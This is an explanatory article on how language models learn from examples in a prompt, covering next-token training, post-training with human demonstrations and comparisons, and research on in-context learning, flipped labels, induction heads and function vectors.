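# Prompting language models with examples, and the cost of human labels in fine-tuning

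## Text prediction, prompts and labels

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Developers first train it only to make these predictions, using enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web. They don't separately train it on tasks such as translation or arithmetic at this stage. Even so, when a user types a few worked examples of a task followed by a new case, the model often completes the new case correctly. OpenAI built GPT-3 to test how far this ability extends. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reported that it could answer trivia questions, unscramble words and do three-digit arithmetic in this way.

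The same kind of model can fail at a simple request. O'Connor's university course slides, *Instructions and Alignment* (2025), reproduce two examples from OpenAI's early work. One prompt asked a GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and the model wrote another request: "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." Another prompt asked for a French translation of "The small dog", and the model continued in English, saying that the dog crossed the road.

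Both outputs are plausible as text. A web page with one exercise in explaining things to children may well have another, and "The small dog" is a good way to start an English sentence. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained the moon-landing failure similarly in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that GPT-3 guesses at a pattern as if the request were "text on a random webpage".

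Developers have closed much of this gap with labels, which are human judgements or answers attached to training examples. Labels cost money, some kinds more than others, and that expense became a main reason to train models on people's preferences between answers as well as on answers people write in full.

### Tokens and the next-token loss

A language model processes and generates text as tokens. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), defines a token as a word or part of a word. In English, most tokens are whole words. Words in other languages are split into smaller pieces. For example, the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words but 27 tokens, including three for *Trägheit* (inertia).

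The textbook's running example is the phrase "So long and thanks for". An illustrative model gives the next token a probability of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". To produce text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the phrase, and runs the model again on the longer phrase. The same loop produces answers to questions. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is a likely next token, and "Darwin" is likely after that, because the training text contains many questions followed directly by their answers.

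Training uses text that already exists. At each position the model gives its probabilities, and the training program looks up the one that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The error at that position is the negative logarithm of this probability. It is zero if the model was certain of the right token, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The next-token loss is the average over all T positions:

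loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(next token | preceding text)

Here is the sum for three tokens, with natural logarithms. The first two probabilities come from the textbook's example, and the third is made up to complete the phrase.

| Preceding text | Actual next token | Probability p | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| So long and thanks for | all | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| So long and thanks for all | the | 0.77 | 0.26 |
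| So long and thanks for all the | fish | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The three errors add up to 1.78, so the loss is 0.59. If the model had given "fish" a probability of only 0.01, the last error would have been 4.61 and the loss 1.90, so one bad prediction can outweigh several good ones. The training program then slightly adjusts all the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to lower the loss, and moves on to more text. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, the program gives the model the real text for each next prediction, rather than what the model would have written, so an early mistake does not affect later predictions.

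The answers in the second column of the table come straight from the text, so this procedure needs no labellers (people paid to write or judge answers for training). Researchers call this self-supervised training. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) contrasts it with an older approach in which a network first learned a task from human labels, such as sorting sentences into positive and negative. Bigger networks needed more labels than were available. Ordinary text is much more plentiful. Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, and practically every one of them was a known answer for the model to predict.

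The loss formula has no term for whether a sentence is true or useful. If a page contains a mistake, the loss falls when the model predicts the mistake.

### Base models and post-training

A model that has had only this next-token training on a large body of text is a base model. Post-training covers everything developers do afterwards to shape it into an assistant. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, draw the line by purpose: post-training is any later training meant to make the model follow users' instructions well, whatever the technique. Jurafsky and Martin list three stages as the current pattern:

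- In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model does more next-token training, this time on instructions paired with good responses.
- Preference-based training uses pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected, and makes responses like the chosen one more probable.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards sets problems that have a clear right answer, such as a sum, and an automatic check supplies the score.

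The assistants that the public uses are post-trained models, but researchers still test base models to see what post-training adds. *ContractBench* (2026) tested ten base models, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 33 tasks that require calling software tools. All ten scored 0%, though this probably reflects unfamiliarity with the required format more than a lack of ability. Base models have never learned the notation for a tool call, so they write ordinary prose, which the checking program cannot process.

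Post-training can also weaken some abilities, such as sampling from a stated distribution. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to choose among options with stated probabilities, for instance A 70% of the time and B 30%, and measured how far the choices strayed from the target on a scale from 0 to 1. They could follow one model, OLMo-2, throughout its training because its developers released every intermediate version. The base model was already not good at the task, with an average distance of 0.24, and the distance rose to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after preference-based training and 0.44 after training on verifiable rewards.

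### Prompts with and without examples

A prompt is the text that a user gives the model to continue. A zero-shot prompt describes the task and gives no examples:

```
Decide whether the hotel review is positive or negative.
Review: The lift was out of order all week.
Verdict:
```

A few-shot prompt contains a few worked examples before the new case:

```
Review: Spotless room and a very kind night porter.
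Verdict: positive
Review: We could hear the motorway until dawn.
Verdict: negative
Review: The lift was out of order all week.
Verdict:
```

With either prompt, the model gives probabilities for the next token, as it did in training. If "negative" gets a higher probability than "positive" after "Verdict:", the review counts as negative. The model's parameters don't change. Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning. The examples affect the output only as part of the preceding text, so they have no effect once the prompt is removed.

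The few-shot version suits a base model because it looks like a document with an obvious next entry. What follows a bare instruction is harder to predict, since on the web it might be an answer, another instruction or a complaint. Examples also help when the instruction alone works fairly well. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with as many as would fit. GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, which left room for between 10 and 100 examples on most tasks.

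One reason Brown and colleagues wanted few-shot prompting to work was the difficulty of collecting labels. The usual method in 2020 was to fine-tune a base model separately for each task, on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Such a dataset is hard to assemble for a task like critiquing a short story, and the next task needs another one. A few-shot prompt needs only a handful of examples, which a user can type in a few minutes.

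### Demonstrations and comparisons

Developers returned to human labels when they wanted models to respond properly to plain requests from people who didn't want to write examples. Two kinds of label matter most, and the moon-landing request can illustrate both.

A demonstration is a complete answer that a labeller writes for the model to imitate. Here the labeller might write: "Three astronauts flew to the Moon in a big rocket. Two of them climbed down a ladder and walked around in puffy white suits. Then all three flew home." (Much of the literature also uses "demonstration" for the worked examples inside a prompt. From here on the word means only an answer written for training.)

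For a comparison, the labeller sees two model answers side by side and picks the better one, without writing anything. Suppose the first answer is the stray request about the theory of gravity, and the second is the reply from OpenAI's improved model that Axios printed, which begins "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw". The labeller picks the second, and the label consists only of that choice.

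A demonstration carries much more information than a comparison, because it supplies a target for every token of the answer rather than one choice between two texts. A comparison is also of little use unless the model can already produce something worth choosing. Xiao and Zhu explain why scoring answers, for instance out of ten, is awkward. In their example, a user asks how to live in a more environmentally friendly way, and four answers recommend, respectively, an electric car or bicycle, fewer possessions, life off the grid, and local food. It is hard to write a marking standard that would lead different people to give each answer the same score. Asking which of two answers is better avoids the need for such a standard.

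### The argument for training on human judgements

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on both demonstrations and comparisons. The paper opens with an argument in three steps:

1. Language models can perform a range of tasks when the prompt gives them some examples.
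2. They nevertheless often make up facts, write biased or toxic text, or fail to do what the user asked.
3. The cause is that their training objective, predicting the next token on a web page, differs from the objective of following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

The paper calls the training objective "misaligned" for this reason. The first two steps are observations, which the examples above support at least in part. The third is a claim about causes, and the argument depends more on it. One objection is that a model trained on better writing than web text would behave better. Chan and colleagues reply that even excellent writing contains deliberate wrong answers, as when a textbook works through a common error to correct it. A model that predicts such books well will sometimes predict the error.

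In the third step, the fault must lie in the next-token loss together with the text it is applied to, because SFT keeps that loss and mainly changes the text. The argument does not imply that a base model is unable to help. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT, described the extra training as a way to "unlock" what GPT-3 could already do, on the grounds that it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training. If that is right, labels mostly teach a model which of its possible continuations people want.

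The case for preference-based training also requires a fourth claim, that written answers are expensive to collect and judgements are cheaper. The first part seems plausible. According to the textbook chapter in O'Connor's slides, writing good training answers is slow and expensive. The chapter's example is Aya, a multilingual project in which 3,000 volunteers, together fluent in 65 languages, wrote 204,000 pairs of instructions and responses.

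Comparisons are usually thought to cost less than written demonstrations, because reading two answers takes less time and skill than writing one. A labeller who ranks nine answers settles 36 pairs, although the pairs overlap so much that they are worth much less than 36 separate judgements. But cheaper labels do not necessarily make it cheaper to improve the model, because that also depends on how many labels of each kind the training needs. In 2022, OpenAI used both, collecting demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards.

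Some of the four steps could hold while others fail. For example, prompting might not need labels, or the labels might introduce new faults. The following sections examine the steps one at a time, starting with why text prediction should teach a model to use examples.

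## Why predicting text teaches a model to use examples

The argument for training on human judgements begins with a language model's ability to do a task after reading a few examples of it. Base models acquire this ability from next-token training alone. Brown and colleagues published the first large body of evidence for it in 2020, using GPT-3, and much of the later research is an attempt to explain their results.

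### GPT-3's gains from examples

On TriviaQA, examples raised GPT-3's score by about 7 points. The gain was much bigger on WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, where GPT-3 answered 14.4% correctly with no examples, 25.3% with one and 41.5% with 64. Brown and colleagues suspected that its questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike most of GPT-3's training text.

LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage indicates that the next word is the last, so a base model gives some probability to words that would continue the sentence. Fill-in-the-blank examples show that the next word must end the passage, and they raised accuracy from 76.2% to 86.4%. A single example lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.5%, perhaps because one example is not enough to establish a pattern.

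Brown and colleagues trained eight models of different sizes, and the gain on WebQuestions grew with size:

| Parameters | Correct with no examples | Correct with 64 examples | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 1.8% | 5.5% | 3.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.6% | 19.6% | 15.0 |
| 13 billion | 8.2% | 33.5% | 25.3 |
| 175 billion | 14.4% | 41.5% | 27.1 |

Larger models gained more points from examples, perhaps partly because they know more answers. The score with examples was 2.9 to 4.3 times the score without them, and this ratio was lowest for the largest model. LAMBADA is better evidence that size affects the use of examples, because examples cut the smallest model's accuracy from 42.7% to 22.0% but helped the largest model.

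Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the prompt or only recognised tasks from its training.

### Inferring the task from the preceding text

Most documents are consistent. A page that lists capitals in the form "France: Paris" usually continues that way, and a model that learns this will predict the rest of the page better. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) turns this observation into a theory. It assumes that every training document has a hidden "concept" that determines what tends to follow what. For example, short biographies tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. The model has to infer what kind of page it is reading from the earlier sentences to predict the later ones well.

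A few-shot prompt requires the same inference. If the prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the pattern is probably a name followed by a nationality, and GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability after "Marie Curie was".

The theory treats this as Bayesian inference. Each possible task starts with a probability, called the prior, which reflects how common the task was in training. The calculation multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of seeing these examples if that were the task:

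p(task | examples) ∝ p(task) × p(examples | task)

The sign ∝ means the results still need rescaling so that they add up to 1. The model's prediction is then an average of what each task would produce, weighted by these probabilities.

Suppose the training text contained only three rules for turning one number into another: double it, square it or add two. The prompt begins with 2→4, which fits all three rules equally well, so the priors don't change. The next example, 3→6, fits only doubling, but text contains mistakes, so the other rules get a likelihood of 0.05 instead of zero.

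| Rule | Prior | Likelihood of 3→6 | Prior × likelihood | Probability after 3→6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.570 | 0.966 |
| Square | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.025 |
| Add two | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.008 |

The products add up to 0.59, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The probability of "double" has risen from 0.6 to about 0.97, so if the next input is 5, the model will almost certainly answer 10. If the second example had been 3→9, the probability of "square" would have risen from 0.3 to 0.89.

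An example like 3→7 fits none of the rules. All three rules give it the same low likelihood, so their probabilities are unchanged after rescaling. Adding 4→10 and 5→13 would not help, although a person might notice that the rule is to multiply by three and subtract two. A model that worked exactly like this could choose among tasks it already knew but could not learn a new one.

Each example that fits "double" and not "square" multiplies the odds in favor of "double" by 19 (0.95 divided by 0.05), so the evidence soon outweighs the prior. Xie and colleagues proved a more general version of this result. The main difficulty was that few-shot prompts are unlike ordinary documents. A biography that has just given a nationality doesn't normally jump to another person's name, as a list of examples does. They showed that the model's answer still becomes the best possible one as examples accumulate,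 provided that the clues within each example outweigh the confusion from these jumps. Both the inputs and the answers provide clues, and longer examples provide more. The proof assumes that the model has learned the statistics of its training text perfectly, and that the task in the prompt was among those in training.

They also trained small networks on artificial text with five concepts, each with its own statistics for which token follows which. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. Examples didn't help networks trained on only one concept or on random sequences. The networks also failed on prompts based on new concepts, as the theory predicts.

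In the experiments, reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10% to 40%, but order makes no difference in the three-rule calculation, because multiplication gives the same product in any order. Real networks therefore seem to approximate the Bayesian calculation at best.

### What the training data has to contain

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, looked for the features of training data that produce the ability to use examples. They trained networks on images of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Most of the networks were transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models. Each training sequence had eight characters with number labels, followed by a ninth character for the network to label. A character normally kept the same label throughout training, so the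 network could memorise the labels. The test used two characters that the network had never seen, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, so the network could label them correctly only by using the examples.

Networks used examples better on this test when a larger share of their training sequences had a ninth character that had already appeared three times among the first eight. Ordinary text has similar clusters of repetition. For example, an unusual surname may occur ten times in one article and hardly anywhere else.

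Having many different characters, each of them rare, also helped. Accuracy on the test improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, presumably because memorising so many labels is slower than looking back at the examples. The ability needed both the clusters and the large number of characters. It improved further when a character's label could change between sequences but stayed the same within each one, just as the meaning of "bank" varies between documents but usually stays the same within one.

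In most of these experiments, networks that were good at using examples were bad at remembering labels from training, whereas language models can do both. Chan, Santoro and colleagues obtained both abilities in one network by making a few characters very common and most rare, with about the same skew as word frequencies in natural languages. Even then, the network remembered labels only for the common characters.

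Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, failed to use examples on the same data. But on the artificial text of Xie and colleagues, a recurrent network did better than the transformers. On one version of that text, it reached 96% accuracy, while the best transformer reached 85%.

Models trained on data other than language can also learn from examples in a prompt. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (2025) tested Evo2, a family of models that predict DNA sequences, on prompts with 1 to 128 examples of a hidden transformation. The models improved steadily as the number of examples grew. *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) found that two video models, Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5, also make fewer errors on visual tasks when given more examples. These results are hard to explain if the ability depends on something peculiar to human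 language.

### Memorised tasks and general rules

In the three-rule example, the network can only choose among rules it already knows. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found that a network needs to train on enough different rules to get past this limitation. Each of their rules was a set of eight hidden numbers. An example had eight inputs and one output, which was calculated by multiplying each input by its matching hidden number, adding up the results, and adding some random noise. A prompt had up to 16 examples.

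They compared the network with two ideal predictors. One of them considers only the rules that were in the training data. It averages these rules, giving less weight to those with larger errors on the examples:

weight of a rule ∝ exp(−(sum of its squared errors) / 2σ²)

Here σ² measures the amount of noise. This is the three-rule calculation again, with more rules and equal priors. The other ideal predictor is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that allows for every possible set of eight numbers, including sets that never occurred in training.

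With up to about 64 training rules, the network behaved like the predictor that considers only known rules, doing very well on those and badly on new ones. With more rules, it moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 rules, extra training on the same rules made the network rely more on the rules it knew. Above that threshold, extra training made it more general, and it then handled new rules nearly as well as ridge regression did.

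Because of this generality, the network's training loss was higher than if it had kept to the known rules. Raventós and colleagues concluded that Bayesian inference over the training tasks cannot fully explain in-context learning.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain why a network might end up with the higher loss. A network that memorises has to store every rule, whereas a general method is the same short procedure however many rules there are. They assume that training favours simple solutions, and they describe the network's output as a weighted average of a memorising predictor and a general one. The weights depend on a formula:

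log odds of memorising = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK^β

N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the loss is with memorising. The last term penalises the extra complexity of memorising, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. They fitted the constants α, β and γ to the networks' behaviour.

Early in training N is small, so the penalty dominates and the network uses the general method. As N grows, the first term can overtake the penalty. The network then switches to memorising and loses its ability to handle new tasks. Earlier researchers had observed this but had no good explanation for it. More tasks mean a larger penalty and a later switch, possibly so late that it never happens in practice.

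In small transformers trained on the regression task, the formula accounted for 97% of the variation in the networks' outputs on average, and it did about as well on two other kinds of task. The formula also led to a disagreement with Raventós and colleagues, because Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks above the threshold still drift towards memorising, though very slowly.

How far this applies to large language models is unclear. The web contains far more kinds of task than these experiments did, which should favour general methods. But the penalty for complexity was smaller in larger networks, which memorised more, and language models are many orders of magnitude larger still. They also presumably have more than two strategies available.

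### Random and flipped labels

Experiments first suggested that language models mostly recognise tasks. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues replaced the labels in few-shot prompts (the answers attached to the examples) with random ones. In the hotel-review prompt, the spotless room might get the verdict "negative". They tested six models, including GPT-3, on up to 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples in each prompt. Random labels lowered scores by at most 5 points in nearly all cases, and generally still gave better scores than prompts with no examples.

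Other changes often lowered performance more. Replacing the input texts with random sentences from another source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most cases. Replacing the usual labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. The models seem to have used the examples mainly to identify a familiar task from the type of text, the format and the range of possible answers. This fits the theory of Xie and colleagues, in which the inputs are also evidence of what the task is.

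But random labels are a fairly weak test of whether models can learn a new task. When there are two possible answers, about half of the random labels are correct by chance. The labels then support the normal task and its reverse about equally, so the model's prior determines which one it follows.

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, used a stronger test. They flipped every label in the examples, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" and negative ones "positive", but scored the models against the original labels. Guessing would score about 50%, and a model could score far below that only by following the flipped examples. The score of text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's InstructGPT models, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models' scores changed little. The largest GPT-3 model's score fell only to about 50%, which suggests that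 size is not the only factor.

The results for small models agree with those of Min and colleagues, who had also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. Models with up to 6 billion parameters often kept nearly all the benefit of examples, though one lost almost 10 points on classification tasks. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the flipped-label test on other models and again found that larger models followed the flipped labels more.

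Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with meaningless ones such as "foo" and "bar". These labels give no hint of the task, so the model has to learn from the examples which kind of text goes with which label. Large models lost only a little accuracy, while small ones lost much more. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, Google's base model PaLM did no better than guessing at 8 and 62 billion parameters, but scored well above chance at 540 billion.

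Post-training improved one of these abilities and weakened the other. Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM that Google had fine-tuned on instructions, was better than PaLM at using meaningless labels. It was worse at following flipped ones, and its score never fell below the level of guessing, while PaLM's fell as low as 31%. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) found that fine-tuning the model on examples with arbitrary labels restored much of the ability to follow flipped labels, even though the fine-tuning data contained none. Instruction training doesn't always remove this ability, since text-davinci-002 had also been trained on instructions and could still follow flipped labels.

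### Tests on newer models

If models weigh examples against a prior, a stronger prior should take more examples to overcome. Suppose the odds are a million to one that "positive" has its usual meaning, and each example with a flipped label halves them. It would take 20 examples to make the odds about even. *Towards the Effect of Examples on In-Context Learning* (2024) found a similar pattern in a simulation with examples that contradicted the training data. With a few examples, the prior outweighed them, but with 20, the network's accuracy on the contradictory task reached about 87%.

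*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a language model can also behave this way. The researchers gave the model sentences about finance with flipped labels and used a formula for updating beliefs to predict how much probability it would give to the flipped label. The predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the results on data not used to fit the formula. The model needed many more examples to flip its labels than to take on a persona.

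The evidence is less clear for small models. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that small models' answers matched the flipped labels 51.6% of the time on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another, hardly better than guessing. But in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), even models with about 1.3 billion parameters learned flipped labels on some tasks, and transformers improved the most as the number of examples grew. The two studies used different tasks, which may explain their different results.

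Another approach is to invent tasks for which the model has no ready answer. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models examples of unfamiliar numerical functions, and the models learned them well. The models still had priors, which favoured jagged functions when there were few inputs and smooth ones when there were many. People tend to expect smooth functions in both cases.

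*CL-bench* (2026) sets tasks much harder than learning a numerical function. Each prompt contains a new system of rules, a new procedure or specialist knowledge that was absent from training. GPT-5.1, the best model in the original test in February 2026, solved 23.7% of the tasks, though newer models may well do better.

Researchers now mostly accept that language models both recognise known tasks and learn new ones, which is how *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) sums up the evidence. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) found both abilities in small transformers. As in the regression experiments, the networks could handle tasks they had not been trained on only if their training tasks were varied enough.

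The distinction affects how well a few examples can replace fine-tuning. They are often sufficient when the base model already knows the task, and answering a request helpfully may be such a task. They work less well when the task conflicts with what the model learned in training. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) compared prompting and fine-tuning on tasks where the model had to answer "yes" when the right answer was "no", and vice versa. Prompting alone did badly, while fine-tuning did much better, especially when the fine-tuned model also had examples in its prompt.

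## What happens inside the model when it reads examples

A model's parameters stay fixed while it reads a few-shot prompt, so the examples can affect the output only through activations, the temporary numbers the network computes from the text. Researchers can record these numbers, change some of them and see how the output changes. Much of this work uses toy models, small networks trained on artificial data, because they are simple enough to trace in detail. Experiments on real language models usually show which parts matter, but not every step of the calculation.

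### Attention

A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and updates it layer by layer. The final vector at the last position determines the probabilities for the next token. Attention lets each position use information from earlier ones. A layer has several attention heads, each of which computes a query, a key and a value vector for every position. The head compares the current position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses these weights to average the values. The result is nearly a copy of one value if its key matches much better than the rest, and a plain average if all the keys match equally well. After the attention heads, a feedforward network processes each position separately.

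### Induction heads

Suppose a text contains the tokens A B, and A appears again later. Two attention heads in different layers can work together to predict B:

1. The first head adds information about each token's predecessor to that token's vector. The vector at B now records that A came just before it.
2. At the second A, the other head searches for a position whose recorded predecessor is A. It finds B and copies it, which makes B more probable as the next token.

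The induction head does the search. This procedure works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of every size. They studied 34 transformers and measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and stayed there. Induction heads formed during the same period. Models with only one layer cannot combine heads across layers, and they formed no induction heads and showed little of this increase.

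On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, for example, a model was better after the jump at completing "The Dursleys", because the name had appeared earlier. It was worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Olsson and colleagues also ran two experiments that gave evidence beyond timing. In the first, they altered the network so that a single head could match on a token's predecessor. One-layer models then improved too, and deeper models improved earlier than before. In the second, they removed induction heads from small trained models, and those without feedforward networks lost almost all their in-context learning. They had no removal results for their largest models, where they described the evidence as mainly correlational.

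Literal copying alone cannot explain few-shot prompting. In the hotel-review prompt, an induction head would find the earlier uses of "Verdict:" and make both "positive" and "negative" more probable. That gives the right format but doesn't determine which answer is correct.

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads in large models can also match tokens by meaning. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found one that helped with translation between English, French and German. They also used a made-up sorting task with lines like "blue pear: 3", where the number stood for the combination of a colour and a fruit. On this task, another induction head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct category. These hand-picked cases don't show how much of the model's in-context learning depends on induction heads.

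### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for activations that represent the task itself. Their method has three steps:

1. They ran a model on many few-shot prompts for one task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and averaged each head's output at the last token.
2. They ran it on prompts with shuffled answers, which hide the task. They replaced one head's output with its average from the proper prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
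3. They selected the heads with the largest effect across many tasks, and added up those heads' average outputs for the task they wanted. The sum is the function vector.

They used just 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They then gave the model a new word with no examples and added the function vector to its activations about a third of the way through the network. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, plurals and translation into French.

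| Model | Parameters | No examples | No examples, with function vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures cover only questions the model answered correctly when given ten examples, so they measure how much of its few-shot ability the vector can reproduce.

The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally continues 'The word "daily" means' with "every day". With the English-to-French vector added, it wrote "tous les jours", although the prompt didn't mention French. The model's parameters already held the ability to translate, and adding one vector was enough to trigger it. This supports the idea that examples often select an ability the base model already has, though the tasks were simple and the models could already do them.

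A function vector contains more than a list of likely answers. When Todd and colleagues converted the country-to-capital vector directly into words, the most probable ones were capitals such as Moscow and Bangkok. But a vector rebuilt from only the 100 most probable words usually worked badly, scoring 4.8% on antonyms compared with 48.2% for the original. Adding the original vector in the last layers had much less effect than adding it in earlier layers, which suggests that it triggers a calculation in the layers that follow.

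Some function vectors can be added and subtracted to make a vector for a new task. Todd and colleagues took the vector for copying the last item in a list, added the one for naming the capital of the first country, and subtracted the one for copying the first item. With the resulting vector, GPT-J named the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it had ten examples. The same arithmetic failed for translating the last word into French, which GPT-J did correctly 6% of the time, compared with 45% with examples.

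*Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) adapted the method to three newer Llama models, each with between 3 and 8 billion parameters.

### Removing each kind of head

Induction heads and the heads that produce function vectors are competing explanations of few-shot prompting. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They removed up to 20% of the heads by replacing each one's output with its average over many prompts, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt.

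At first, both kinds of head seemed to matter, though removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more. But the two kinds are hard to separate, because a head that scores high on one measure tends to score fairly high on the other. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test, removing induction heads but keeping the strongest function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this lowered accuracy about as little as removing heads at random. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the strongest induction heads still lowered accuracy considerably, and the difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

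Yin and Steinhardt used 26 tasks to identify function-vector heads and 19 others to test the effect of removing them. Using separate tasks reduces the risk that the result simply follows from the definition, since researchers identify these heads by their effect on few-shot answers.

The results differ from those of Olsson and colleagues mostly because the studies measured different things. Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model's loss falls later in a text, which can reflect repeated names and phrases that induction heads are good at predicting. When Yin and Steinhardt used that measure, removing induction heads generally did more damage than removing function-vector heads in all but the smallest models, although the gap narrowed as models got larger.

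Induction heads may still be necessary during training. In seven models with saved intermediate versions, they appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many of them had started as induction heads, but no function-vector head became an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that induction heads help models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. Suppressing induction heads during training would test this directly by showing whether function-vector heads still form.

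### Four strategies in a toy model

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found both mechanisms in networks small enough to trace. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, which move between a fixed set of states (ten here) with probabilities that depend only on the current state. They drew K chains at random before training and generated each training sequence from one of them. The network had to predict the next state without being told which chain it was seeing.

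There are four ways to do this. The network can generalise, using only statistics from the sequence in front of it, or it can memorise the K chains and work out which one it is seeing. In either case, it can count single states or pairs of neighbouring states. Here is roughly what each strategy does with the short sequence A B A C A B A:

| | Single states | Pairs of states |
|---|---|---|
| **Generalise** | Predict states in proportion to how often they have occurred: A 4/7, B 2/7, C 1/7 | Predict what has followed A so far: B 2/3, C 1/3 |
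| **Memorise** | Find the training chain that best fits the single-state counts, then use its stored probabilities for what follows A | Find the training chain that best fits the pair counts, then use its stored probabilities for what follows A |

In the toy setting, memorising corresponds to the Bayesian choice among known tasks. It therefore fails on new chains, but it needs a shorter sequence to predict well on known ones.

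To trace the circuits, Gibson and colleagues replaced the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average and measured how much the output changed. They found a different circuit for each strategy:

- **Generalising from single states.** The first attention layer averages over the whole sequence, and a feedforward network turns this average into a prediction.
- **Memorising from single states.** The first attention layer computes the same average. The feedforward networks combine it with the current state to retrieve the stored probabilities.
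- **Generalising from pairs.** This is an induction head that averages. The first attention layer records each state's predecessor, and the second finds every earlier occurrence of the current state and averages what came next.
- **Memorising from pairs.** The first layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a code. The second attention layer averages these codes into a single "task vector", which identifies the chain. The last feedforward network combines this vector with the current state to make the prediction.

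The task vector is much like a function vector. When the researchers took a task vector from a sequence produced by chain B and inserted it while the network was reading a sequence from chain A, the network predicted according to chain B.

All the networks began by generalising from single states. Their later behaviour depended on K, the number of chains they were trained on. With fewer than about 94 chains, they memorised the chains and never formed an induction head. With between about 94 and 7,000, they formed an induction head and could handle new chains, but later switched to memorising and lost this ability. Above about 7,000, they should keep generalising however long they train. This upper value is an estimate, because the switch to memorising takes longer and longer as K approaches it, and a second method gave about 5,000.

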